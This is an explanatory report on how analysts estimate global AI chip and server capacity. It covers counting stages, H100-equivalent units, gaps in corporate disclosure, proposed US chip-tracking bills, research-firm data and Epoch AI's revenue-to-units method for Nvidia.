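# Estimating the world's AI computing power when AI server sales are not published

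## AI chips, AI servers and what is being counted

The world's AI computing power is the combined capacity of the processors that companies, universities and governments use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. Most of it comes from processors designed for this work and installed in data centres, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. These processors are called AI chips or accelerators, and an AI server is a computer that holds several of them. Training means adjusting a model's parameters on large amounts of data, and inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Both require vast numbers of simple arithmetic operations, so the amount of hardware available limits how much of either can happen.

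No company or agency publishes a count of that hardware, so researchers estimate it. Nvidia, the largest seller, reports revenue every quarter but unit numbers only occasionally, and Google does not disclose how many TPUs it buys. The most fully documented estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its open database, *AI Chip Sales*, lists chips by designer, model and quarter. To judge an estimate, readers need to know which chips it covers, at what stage between production and use it counts them, and in what unit.

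### From designer to data centre

Nvidia designs its Blackwell generation of chips, which began shipping in late 2024, and pays TSMC in Taiwan to make them. TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs. It prints the circuits on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into small rectangles called dies. A packaging plant then mounts the dies on a shared base beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds them data. When buyers say "a chip" or "a GPU", they mean the finished package.

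A Blackwell package contains two large processor dies, so counting dies gives twice the number of chips. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* points out that he was counting dies, so the number of chips was 3 million.

The package next goes to a server maker, which adds ordinary processors, memory, networking and cooling. Nvidia sells some complete servers itself, but firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of them, or the hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon) arrange the assembly of their own. A typical server of the previous generation held eight GPUs. Most Blackwell chips go into a rack-scale system, a whole cabinet sold as one machine. One such cabinet, the GB200 NVL72, holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors across 18 compute nodes,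 according to TechRadar's *Kioxia says enterprise SSDs can serve as a viable alternative to HBM*. "One server" can therefore mean four GPUs (a single node), eight, or 72.

The last party is the owner, who needs a building with enough electricity and cooling, and fast links to join the cabinets into one system. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* puts SpaceX's Colossus 2, one of the largest sites, at 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 chips (the GB300 is an upgrade released midway through the Blackwell generation), which would fill more than 7,600 cabinets of 72. Owners do not always use their chips themselves, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates the computing power that a developer uses from the computing power that it owns. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rents TPUs from Google's cloud.

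Google designs the overall architecture of its own chip, the TPU. Broadcom, a chip company, does the physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google, so the sale in public accounts is Broadcom's. Most of the chips go straight into Google's data centres. More companies are now designing chips for their own use. Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* reported the unveiling of OpenAI's inference chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026.

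### Five quantities on one day

Along this route there are five places to count, and news reports often use one word, "shipments" or "installed", for several of them.

- **Chips made** are packages that have come out of the packaging plant in working order.
- **Chips shipped** have reached their first buyer, who is often a server maker and not the final owner.
- **Servers sold** are complete machines that a server maker has sold.
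- **The installed base** is every chip that owners have received so far and have not retired.
- **Capacity in operation** is the part of the installed base that has power, cooling and network links and is available for work.

Suppose Nvidia orders 100,000 Blackwell chips, all for NVL72 cabinets, and someone counts them on 31 December. The numbers are invented.

| Quantity | State of the batch on 31 December | Chips |
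|---|---|---|
| Chips made | The packaging plant has finished the whole batch | 100,000 |
| Chips shipped | Nvidia has delivered nine-tenths to server makers and holds the rest in stock | 90,000 |
| Servers sold | Server makers have sold 1,000 cabinets | 72,000 |
| Installed base | 900 cabinets have reached their owners; 100 are in transit | 64,800 |
| Capacity in operation | 600 cabinets have power and are running | 43,200 |

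Every row is correct, though the top figure is more than twice the bottom one. The server row is also ambiguous, because a market analyst who counts cabinets would report 1,000 servers sold, while one who counts compute nodes would report 18,000.

Epoch AI says it aims to count chips that have been delivered and are ready for installation or use, whether or not they are online yet. In the invented batch, that count would fall somewhere between the second row and the fourth. Labels tend to change when others republish a number. GDELT Cloud, a data service that redistributes the Epoch figures, describes them in *AI chip sales* as "cumulative installed compute", which a customer could easily read as machines now running. In that batch, treating chips shipped as chips in operation would overstate working capacity by a factor of two. The time real chips spend between sale and use varies by owner.

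Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its total, although it puts a chip's typical lifespan at three to six years. This makes little difference while sales are growing quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that steady rate, chips more than three years old would make up only about 6% of all the computing power ever sold. If sales level off, old chips will become a larger share of the total, and the missing retirements will start to matter.

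Chips shipped in a quarter are a flow, while the installed base is a stock, and the two grow at different rates. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled, while the amount added during the year was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. A growth rate is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear whether it describes the stock or the flow.

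### Operations per second and the H100-equivalent

Counting chips is a poor way to measure computing power because their speeds differ so much. Estimates usually add up the chips' speeds instead. A chip's speed is the number of operations (multiplications or additions) it can perform per second. Manufacturers publish this figure, usually in teraflops (trillions of operations per second) or, for large systems, exaflops (millions of teraflops).

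A chip's speed depends on how precisely it stores each number. A number stored in 16 binary digits, or bits, is more precise than one stored in 8, but the chip needs more circuitry to process it. As a rule, halving the bits doubles the peak speed, so a teraflop figure is of little use without its number format. Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations because AI companies now use them widely for inference, and the main laboratories also use them for training. It uses the "dense" figure, which assumes that the chip performs every operation. Manufacturers sometimes advertise a higher figure that assumes the chip can skip multiplications by zero.

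Teraflops in the billions mean nothing to most readers, so analysts restate the sum in terms of a familiar chip, the Nvidia H100, which was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The conversion is

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ H100's peak 8-bit speed).

The H100's dense 8-bit peak is about 1,979 teraflops. The peak for Google's seventh-generation TPU, the TPUv7, is about 4,614 teraflops, roughly 2.3 times as high, so 100,000 TPUv7s count as about 230,000 H100-equivalents.

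Converting chip counts to H100-equivalents can reverse the ranking of two products. For the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI estimated sales of about 325,000 Nvidia H20s, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US limits on exports to China, and about 173,000 of Google's TPU v6e. Each H20 is worth only about 0.15 of an H100 and each TPU v6e about 0.93, so the H20s come to about 49,000 H100-equivalents and the TPUs to about 161,000. The conversion also changes growth rates. According to the findings listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second, but their computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because more of them were newer models.

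### What the unit leaves out

A chip reaches its peak speed only if data arrive fast enough. To produce each token (a word or fragment of a word), a chip running a language model has to read the model's parameters and a stored record of the text so far from memory. When the memory is slow, the arithmetic circuits sit idle. Large models do not fit on one chip, so the links between chips can also cause delays. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns that limits such as memory bandwidth can hold back an accelerator that looks excellent on operations per second.

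The clearest example is the H200, an H100 with better memory. Epoch AI counts it as exactly one H100-equivalent because its peak speed is the same, but the two chips are not equal for jobs limited by memory. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 141 gigabytes of memory for the H200 against 80 for the H100, and 4.8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth against 3.35.

In November 2026 Epoch AI published a second measure, the Inference Performance Index, which takes account of memory and communication between chips (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent, carrying out a long task in many steps (ixbt.com, 2026, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*). Each request comes with 262,000 tokens of earlier text already in storage and about 1,000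 new tokens to process. By this estimate, one GB300 can serve as many requests as eight H200s, a much wider gap than the one between their peak speeds.

The choice of measure changes the world total a good deal. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the 8-bit computing power of all AI chips sold to date grew 2.6 times, while their capacity for agent work grew 4.6 times. The ixbt.com article gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the larger figure. It attributes the difference to Blackwell chips, which by mid-2026 made up half of the peak computing power and about 73% of the capacity for agent work.

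The index has limits too, because it describes only one workload and leaves out how mature the software is. When Epoch AI tested it against Kimi K3, an openly available language model, the GB300's real throughput was about half of what the index predicted. Any measure built around memory also misjudges some chips of unusual design. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of the chip company Groq, whose processor moves data at 150 terabytes per second from memory on the chip itself. Because the processor has no high-bandwidth memory, it would add nothing to a worldwide total of such memory.

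Measured speed has problems too, because it varies with the workload and the software. Nvidia trained a model on 512 GB300 chips and got 1,258 teraflops from each when the training texts were 8,000 tokens long, but only 883 when they were a million tokens long, according to *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026). Hardwareluxx reports that in the latest round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark for training, Nvidia improved its results by 20 to 85% on unchanged hardware, depending on the model. An estimator who counted measured speed would have to revise the size of the world's stock every time the software changed. Peak 8-bit speed is crude, but it stays fixed once the chip leaves the factory, which is a fair reason to keep the H100-equivalent as the basic unit and use the other measures as corrections for particular questions.

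### Who needs the totals

Forecasters of AI progress use estimates of computing power to ask whether hardware will hold the field back. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Export-control officials need to know how many chips a sale to China would take from other buyers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security requires a judgement on this but gives no method for making it, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that has proposed one. Officials also use a different unit, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. They need to know where chips end up as well, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports trade records consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. Electricity planners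 want estimates in watts. Epoch AI's first published total, in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, was more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and the chips would draw over 10 gigawatts. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so the sites would need about 20 gigawatts if every chip were in use, but a count of delivered chips doesn't show how many are running.

### The steps of an estimate

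Companies publish revenue more readily than unit sales, so an estimate usually starts with a chip designer's revenue. The estimator splits it among chip models and divides each part by an average selling price to get a number of chips. Comparing this number with server makers' sales helps show how many chips have gone into machines, provided that no chip is counted twice. The estimator then uses customs records and company statements to divide the total among regions. Each step introduces error, and the estimator combines these errors into a range for the final figure. Physical and financial limits, such as the number of packages that plants can finish or the amount that buyers have spent, can rule out part of that range. If a company later discloses a real number, as Huang did for Blackwell, the estimator can find out how far off the estimate was, but this may take years or never happen.

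## Why unit sales are missing, and what is published instead

A company listed on a US stock exchange has to publish its revenue every quarter. No rule requires it to publish prices, sales by model or the number of units sold, and most sellers of AI chips choose not to publish unit sales. US accounting rules, like the international rules that most other countries follow, require a company to report revenue and profit for each segment, meaning each part of the business whose results top management reviews separately. The company also has to break down revenue by region and by groups of similar products, and disclose any customer that brings in a tenth or more of total revenue. Because segments follow the company's own organisation, it has considerable freedom over how finely it divides the figures.

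Chip companies can publish unit counts. Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, reports how many units it made and sold in its annual report, though only as totals across all its product lines, according to Epoch AI.

AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, reports its AI chips in a Data Center segment that also includes its ordinary server processors. Suppose the segment's revenue rises by $1 billion in a quarter and an AI chip sells for $20,000 (both figures are invented). AMD has sold 50,000 more AI chips if they account for the whole rise, but may have sold no more than before if server processors account for it. The accounts don't show which happened, so an estimator has to rely on what AMD's executives tell investors about the results. Nvidia gives more detail by separating computing revenue from networking revenue, but the computing figure still combines several generations of GPU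 with ordinary processors, software and cloud services.

### Chips that are never sold, and prices that stay private

Google and Amazon keep most of their own chips rather than selling them. Google records its payments to Broadcom for TPUs as equipment, in the same total as buildings, cooling plant and Nvidia GPUs. It then earns money from the chips through search, advertising and cloud rental, none of which counts as chip revenue. Broadcom's accounts don't isolate the TPUs either, because its quarterly AI revenue figure also covers its other custom-chip customers and its networking parts.

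Amazon's chips are harder to trace, because Amazon bought a chip designer, Annapurna Labs, and does much of the work on Trainium itself. Amazon said that revenue from its Trainium2 chip grew 150% in one quarter of 2025, but Epoch AI points out that this revenue is the rent cloud customers paid. Rent can rise because Amazon has installed more chips or because customers have started using chips that were already installed.

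This part of the market is growing. The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES expects 25.95 million high-end accelerators to ship worldwide in 2027, according to *2027年高階AI加速器突破2500萬顆 ASIC出貨首超GPU*, an article on the Taiwanese news site UDN. Google would account for 8.01 million of them and Amazon for 2.55 million, together about two-fifths. Some of these chips may become easier to trace because Google and Amazon now also look for outside buyers, according to UDN's *2027科技產業大預測／全球AI server出貨量年增36% 增幅優於2026年*, which reports on a seminar by TrendForce, another Taiwanese research firm. Sales to outside buyers produce revenue, though the seller decides whether to report it separately.

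Even companies that sell their servers normally have a reason to keep unit sales private. Their revenue is public, so anyone who knew the number of units could calculate the average price. Large buyers negotiate individually, and a hyperscaler that knew the average could tell whether it was overpaying. Competitors could also work out which products were selling. List prices have mostly disappeared too. Epoch AI found one for the DGX A100, an eight-GPU server that Nvidia launched in 2020 at $199,000, and thinks it may have been the last flagship Nvidia AI product to have one. Executives occasionally announce volumes, but usually as rounded totals that cover more than a year of sales.

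### Duties to report sales or locations

No US law requires a chip company to publish its unit sales or where its chips are. Officials have part of this information. A company that wants to export advanced AI chips to a restricted destination must apply to the Commerce Department for a licence and state what it wants to ship, how many and to whom. The department keeps these applications confidential, and the company may not export everything the licence allows. Customs offices record what crosses a border, but their published totals combine AI chips with other goods. Neither system covers sales within the United States.

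Congress may soon add to these duties. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to let three chip bills into the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

The AI Overwatch Act, one of two bills that bear on where AI chips go, would extend licensing. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) describes the version that a House committee approved in January. Exporters would need a licence for any chip above a set performance level, and they could not sell chips above a higher limit to countries of concern. Congress could block a licence by joint resolution. Officials would see more of the planned exports, but through licence applications rather than sales.

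The Chip Security Act, which aims to stop smuggling to China, could come closer to a census. Within a year of its passage, the Commerce Department would have to require some way of detecting diversion of every advanced chip sent abroad. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March, under which "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved site would qualify. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists two other options, a written assurance from the company and a ping. A ping is a signal that the chip must respond to, and the response time limits how far away the chip can be. Commerce would choose among these three options.

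That choice matters to estimators because regular inventories at every foreign site with US chips would count much of the installed base abroad, while written assurances would add little to what sellers already know. The committee leaned towards lighter requirements. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), it left out compulsory location tracking, let companies' existing security practices count as a mechanism and allowed Commerce to waive parts of the rules.

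The bill would require chip makers to pass on credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, and Commerce would write rules on reporting unapproved moves and changes of end user. These duties would not cover chips that stay where they were approved to go.

People disagree about whether even this would work. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners could move smuggled chips off-site before an audit unless inspectors arrived at random or at very short notice. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America reports that Foster has nothing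 in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Even a strict version would cover only exports, so it would leave most of the world's hardware uncounted. The United States accounted for 67.4% of the world's server revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to the research firm IDC (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026, *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion*). The reports would also go to Commerce, not to the public.

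### What research firms sell and what they give away

Market research firms count AI servers and chips and sell the counts. ABI Research's *AI Server Shipments and Revenue Market Data Overview* (2025) is 13 pages long and starts at $1,950. Gartner makes public two sentences of its outlook for AI servers from *Forecast Analysis* (O'Connell, 2025) and reserves the rest for clients. The free DIGITIMES page on 2025 shipments lists the titles of charts that break down high-end servers by manufacturer, customer and configuration. An estimator would want those breakdowns, but only subscribers can open the charts.

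A total published without its breakdown can mislead. The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million of its own AI chips in 2024, but Epoch AI had only the total. Trainium2 probably made up a few hundred thousand of these chips, which would leave about a million older ones, while a SemiAnalysis chart suggested roughly 200,000 older ones. Omdia may have counted more older chips than SemiAnalysis or more Trainium2s than anyone else, and its table would show which. Epoch AI kept the whole range from 200,000 to 1 million. The uncertainty matters less here because the older chips are only about 30% as powerful as a Trainium2.

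The public gets press releases and news stories about them, and each firm's free figures cover something different. IDC publishes a quarterly tracker of server sales, which sorts servers by whether the maker installed a GPU, another kind of accelerator, or neither. Its definition sets no minimum performance, so a server with one modest graphics card falls into the same class as a node of an NVL72. TPU servers come under "other accelerated", together with machines that contain FPGAs, which are chips that a customer can reconfigure after manufacture. If the owner adds an accelerator later, IDC still counts the server as non-accelerated. IDC's release on the first quarter is *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026).

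TrendForce also counts FPGA machines as AI servers, and they made up 3.2% of its 2025 total. It mostly publishes growth rates, and ServerNews notes in *TrendForce* that the firm gave no absolute figures. UDN's *研調：2027年 CSP 資本支出總額破1.5兆美元 AI 伺服器產值年增90%* (2026) gives the latest rates and an estimate of the market's value.

DIGITIMES does publish unit figures, and it counts high-end servers, whose chips use high-bandwidth memory, as a separate class. UDN's *今年全球AI伺服器出貨將破250萬台 GB300、Neo Cloud、OEM為關鍵* (2026) reports the DIGITIMES forecast for 2026.

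Gartner measures what buyers spend on "AI-optimised servers", a term its free summary does not define, whereas IDC measures what server makers earn. Mathur's *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027* reports Gartner's forecast of November 2026. Omdia's free figures, reported in Evertiq's *Omdia lifts 2026 semiconductor outlook as AI-driven memory constraints intensify* (2026), cover the chip industry's revenue and do not count AI servers.

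| Firm and source | What it counts | Unit | Free figures | Forecast or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC: Seminara and Fernandez | Servers with a built-in GPU; servers with another built-in accelerator | Makers' revenue | First quarter of 2026: $68.9 billion and $17.7 billion | Outcome |
| IDC: Stolarski and colleagues | The same | Makers' revenue; average price of a GPU server | Second quarter of 2026: $87.4 billion and $27.5 billion; $170,200 | Outcome |
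| TrendForce: ServerNews | Servers with GPUs, custom chips or FPGAs | Growth in machines | 2025: up 24.2% | Outcome |
| TrendForce: UDN | The same | Growth in machines; market value | 2026: up 32.2%, about $479 billion | Forecast |
| DIGITIMES | AI servers; high-end AI servers | Machines | 2025: 1.81 million, over 1 million high-end | Forecast |
| DIGITIMES: UDN | The same | Machines | 2026: over 2.5 million, 2.37 million high-end | Forecast |
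| Gartner: O'Connell | "AI-optimised servers" | Machines; buyers' spending | 2029: 3.7 million, $461 billion | Forecast |
| Gartner: Mathur | "AI-optimised servers" | Buyers' spending | 2026: $527.6 billion | Forecast |
| Omdia: Evertiq | Chips for computing and data storage | Revenue | 2026: over $700 billion | Forecast |

Each outcome in the last column is also an estimate, which the firm made after the period ended. None of these summaries includes an error range.

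### Working out what one "server" is

The free summaries rarely specify whether they count four-GPU nodes, eight-GPU machines or whole cabinets, but dividing the number of chips by the number of servers usually shows which. DIGITIMES expects accelerator shipments to grow by 64.5% in 2027, to about 26 million, which implies about 15.8 million in 2026. Divided among its 2.37 million high-end servers, that is between six and seven chips each, which fits a count of four-GPU nodes and eight-GPU machines rather than whole cabinets.

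DIGITIMES's figures don't fit together if each NVL72 cabinet counts as one server. It expects NVL72 systems to make up 42% of shipments, according to UDN. If that is a share of high-end servers, it comes to nearly 1 million units. One million cabinets would hold about 72 million GPUs, more than four times as many accelerators as DIGITIMES expects from all companies together. If the units are nodes instead, 1 million of them would hold 4 million GPUs and fill about 55,000 cabinets.

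UDN's *AI 伺服器 2027需求續強 法人估全球出貨量年增24%* quotes unnamed investment analysts with a higher estimate, who expect Nvidia to ship 80,000 cabinets in 2026. They also forecast 5.5 million AI servers for 2027, and specify that they are counting trays (the trade's word for nodes), not cabinets. The two cabinet figures are about 45% apart. Part of the gap may come from cabinets other than the NVL72, but the articles don't include enough detail to check.

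IDC's release for the second quarter of 2026 omits the number of GPU servers sold but contains enough to calculate it. Revenue of $87.4 billion at an average price of $170,200 gives about 513,000 machines. IDC also states that revenue grew 28.1% over the year and that the average price a year earlier was $118,600, which gives about 575,000 machines for that earlier quarter. The calculated fall of 10.7% is close to the 10.8% that Stolarski and colleagues report.

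IDC's average price also suggests that IDC may count each node, rather than the whole cabinet, as a server. SemiAnalysis put the price of a GB200 NVL72 cabinet at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, a range that Epoch AI quotes. That is $178,000 to $194,000 for each of the cabinet's 18 nodes, which is close to IDC's average. This is weak evidence, because a few expensive cabinets among many cheap machines could produce the same average.

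Gartner's 2029 forecast of $461 billion for 3.7 million AI servers works out to about $125,000 each. An eight-GPU H100 server cost roughly $270,000 in 2023, according to a SemiAnalysis figure that Epoch AI cites, and a node of an NVL72 also costs more than $125,000. Gartner would hardly have forecast so low an average if it counted only machines of this class, so its category must include many cheaper ones, such as servers with one or two small accelerators. IDC's average for mid-2025, about when Gartner made its forecast, was $118,600, which suggests that IDC's GPU class was about as broad.

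Counting all 3.7 million machines as eight-GPU servers would give 29.6 million chips, a large overestimate. Suppose the cheaper machines cost $30,000 each, a price invented for the example. For the average to be $125,000, about 40% of the servers would have to be eight-GPU machines at $270,000. These would hold about 12 million chips and account for roughly 85% of the spending. Including cheaper machines in the category therefore distorts the number of servers far more than the total spending.

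Definitions can also change within one firm. DIGITIMES forecast 1.81 million AI servers for 2025, of which over a million were high-end. Its later forecast has high-end shipments growing 56% to 2.37 million in 2026, which implies about 1.52 million in 2025. This looks more like a change in how DIGITIMES classifies servers than a far better year than expected, because the number of AI servers below the high-end class seems to shrink from as many as 800,000 in the first forecast to little more than 130,000 in the second.

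Another two of its figures are inconsistent. The 2026 forecast puts AI servers at more than 15% of all servers shipped. A separate DIGITIMES report, covered in UDN's *研調：全年伺服器出貨估1895萬台創新高 年增14.2%* (2026), puts total server shipments at 18.95 million, which would mean more than 2.8 million AI servers. The two reports may use different dates or definitions.

### Growth rates, dates and money

TrendForce's growth rates of 24.2% for 2025, 32.2% for 2026 and 36% for 2027 would make 2027 shipments about 2.2 times those of 2024, but they don't give the number of servers shipped in any year. Applying them to another firm's unit count is unreliable because the two firms may count different categories of server. For example, raising the 1.81 million machines that DIGITIMES forecast for 2025 by TrendForce's 32.2% gives 2.4 million for 2026, close to DIGITIMES's own 2.5 million. Another year at 36% gives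 about 3.3 million for 2027, against the investment analysts' 5.5 million. Those analysts expect growth of 77%, more than twice TrendForce's rate.

In July 2025 TrendForce forecast that AI server shipments would grow 24.3% that year (*Geopolitical Tensions and US Export Restrictions Slightly Temper AI Server Shipment Growth*, 2025), and it later reported growth of 24.2%. It produced both numbers from the same kind of evidence, so the match shows that its method is consistent but is little evidence that the count is right.

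Forecasts in this market go out of date quickly, and news stories often repeat them without the date of issue. Assuming steady growth, Gartner's July 2025 forecast implied spending of about $226 billion on AI-optimised servers in 2026. By early 2026 Gartner expected these servers to account for 17% of $2.52 trillion in AI spending, or about $428 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Gartner*. In November its forecast for 2026 was $527.6 billion, more than it had earlier forecast for 2029. TrendForce has revised its forecast less. It raised its figure for 2026 growth in AI server shipments from 28.3% to nearly 31% in August, as Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) reports, and then to 32.2%. IDC's *Servers Market Insights* (2026) mixes two editions on one page, giving the size of the whole server market in 2026 as $685.1 billion in the text and $701.6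 billion in the table.

Forecasts of the same age agree much better on AI server revenue than on the number of servers. For 2026, TrendForce expects revenue of about $479 billion and Gartner $527.6 billion. IDC gives no full-year total for accelerated servers, but its two quarterly releases add up to $201.5 billion for the first half, or about 70% of all server revenue. If that share holds, IDC's full-year forecast of $685.1 billion for all servers implies about $478 billion. The three figures are within about 10% of one another, although they measure slightly different things. Some of the agreement may arise because all three firms can draw on the same companies' accounts. Even so, an estimator with only free data can rely more on revenue than on any published number of servers.

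Revenue is an imperfect guide to unit sales because prices change, and this problem grew worse in 2026. Memory became much more expensive, and IDC names this and the rationing of components as the main reasons that servers cost more. Omdia's analysts, cited by Evertiq, likewise attribute the growth in chip revenue in 2026 mainly to higher prices rather than to more units. Dividing IDC's $87.4 billion by the previous year's average price gives 737,000 GPU servers for the second quarter, about 44% more than IDC's own figures imply.

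## Turning revenue into a number of chips

Nvidia is the easiest seller to estimate, because it reports its computing revenue separately. Epoch AI converts that revenue into chips with one formula, which it applies to each model in each quarter:

units = compute revenue × hardware share × model's share of revenue ÷ average selling price.

The hardware share is the part of compute revenue that comes from physical products rather than software or cloud rental. Because the formula only multiplies and divides, an error in any input causes an error of about the same percentage in the chip count. Setting a chip model's share 10% too high makes the count 10% too high, while setting its price 10% too high makes the count about 9% too low. The same arithmetic works for some other chip designers, but the estimator must infer the revenue or the price from weaker evidence.

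### Nvidia's revenue and its split among models

Compute revenue is the most certain input because Nvidia publishes it. It was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025 and $111.0 billion in the next three quarters. Epoch AI has to assume a split only for 2022, when no separate networking figure is available, and it assumes compute was 75% of data-centre revenue. The hardware share of compute revenue is nearly as certain. Software and cloud rental brought in about $2 billion in 2024, against roughly $100 billion of compute revenue, so Epoch AI's range of 95 to 99% for hardware can change the result by only a few per cent.

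Dividing the revenue among chip models is harder. Nvidia gives no regular breakdown, so Epoch AI relies on what executives tell investors when they present the results. Executives said that Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and made up "nearly 70%" of data-centre compute revenue in the next quarter. They were less precise about the GB300, giving a figure of "tens of billions" by July 2025, which Epoch AI reads as perhaps half of Blackwell sales.

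China accounted for about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, so Epoch AI attributes about 13% of Nvidia's compute revenue to the H20, the chip made for that market, from its launch in February 2024. Nvidia's H20 sales in the spring of 2025 were $4.6 billion, again about 13% of compute revenue.

Epoch AI also simplifies by counting the H200 together with the H100 and ignoring the L40, a weaker data-centre GPU from 2023. Any L40 revenue is therefore counted as H100 revenue. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023. Nobody outside Nvidia knows whether that forecast was right, but if it was, about 65,000 to 98,000 of the roughly 890,000 H100s in Epoch AI's count for 2023 never existed.

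Splitting revenue wrongly between chip generations causes the largest errors while two generations are on sale together. At the middle of Epoch AI's price ranges, moving $1 billion of 2025 revenue from the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) to Blackwell removes about 39,000 Hopper chips from the estimate and adds about 27,000 Blackwells. The next overlap is starting. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, but had recognised no revenue from it by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

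### A price for each model

The price in the formula is the amount Nvidia receives per chip, which can be well below what the final owner pays. Epoch AI sets a price range for each chip model from press reports, analysts' estimates and its own calculations of production cost.

| Chip | Year of sale | Price range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (the H100's predecessor) | 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 | Reports of about $10,000 for a bare chip |
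| H100 and H200 | 2022–2023 | $27,000–35,000 | Few reliable reports, during a shortage |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | Reports of $20,000–25,000, adjusted upwards |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | Server prices, adjusted upwards |
| H20 | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | Reports of $12,000–15,000 |
| H20 | 2025 | $10,000–13,000 | The same reports |
| GB200 | From late 2024 | $33,000–42,000 | Rack prices, less networking |
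| GB300 | From mid-2025 | $38,000–49,000 | GB200 range plus 10–20% |

There are three reasons for the upward adjustments to the H100 and H200 prices. First, the H200 has 61 gigabytes more memory than the H100, which costs Nvidia about $1,000. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, is about 75%, so the H200 would sell for about $4,000 more than the H100 if Nvidia earned its usual margin on the memory. Second, some of Nvidia's revenue comes from server parts. Third, a public statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about total Hopper sales implies an average price of about $25,000.

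Epoch AI partly fitted its H100 range to Nvidia's own total, so that total isn't an independent test of the range. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 the researchers found a bug that had made their code use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than they intended. Fixing it pushed the count of H100s and H200s above what Nvidia had apparently sold, so they raised their price assumptions a little, and their estimated total ended up almost where it had been.

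The H20 estimate has a similar problem. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for 2024 add up to about 963,000 H20s, close to the 1 million that Reuters reported from analysts. But Reuters also reported H20 revenue of over $12 billion, and Epoch AI used that report to choose its price range, so the two counts are not fully independent.

Huang said in March 2024 that a Blackwell chip on its own would cost "30, 40 thousand dollars". Epoch AI also estimated the price from the production cost, which it put at about $6,400 for a B200, the GPU inside the GB200. At a gross margin of 75 to 80%, the price would be roughly $25,600 to $32,000. The two price ranges barely overlap, and Epoch AI gives the cost-based estimate less weight because it doesn't know Nvidia's margin on this chip.

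The GB300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory than the GB200. At a cost of $15 a gigabyte and a 75% margin, the extra memory alone would add $6,000 to the price, which is the high end of the 10 to 20% premium in the table.

### One quarter worked through

In the quarter to January 2025, Nvidia had $11 billion of Blackwell revenue. This is already the revenue of one generation, so the estimator can skip the model's share and only has to divide by the price:

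- $11 billion ÷ $42,000 ≈ 260,000 chips
- $11 billion ÷ $33,000 ≈ 330,000 chips

This estimate assumes that the whole $11 billion is compute revenue. If Nvidia included the networking equipment inside the racks in that figure, the true number of chips is lower. Networking made up 18% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in one quarter of 2025, which Epoch AI treats as a rough upper bound on networking's share of a rack's price. Subtracting 18% leaves about $9 billion, or between 215,000 and 273,000 chips.

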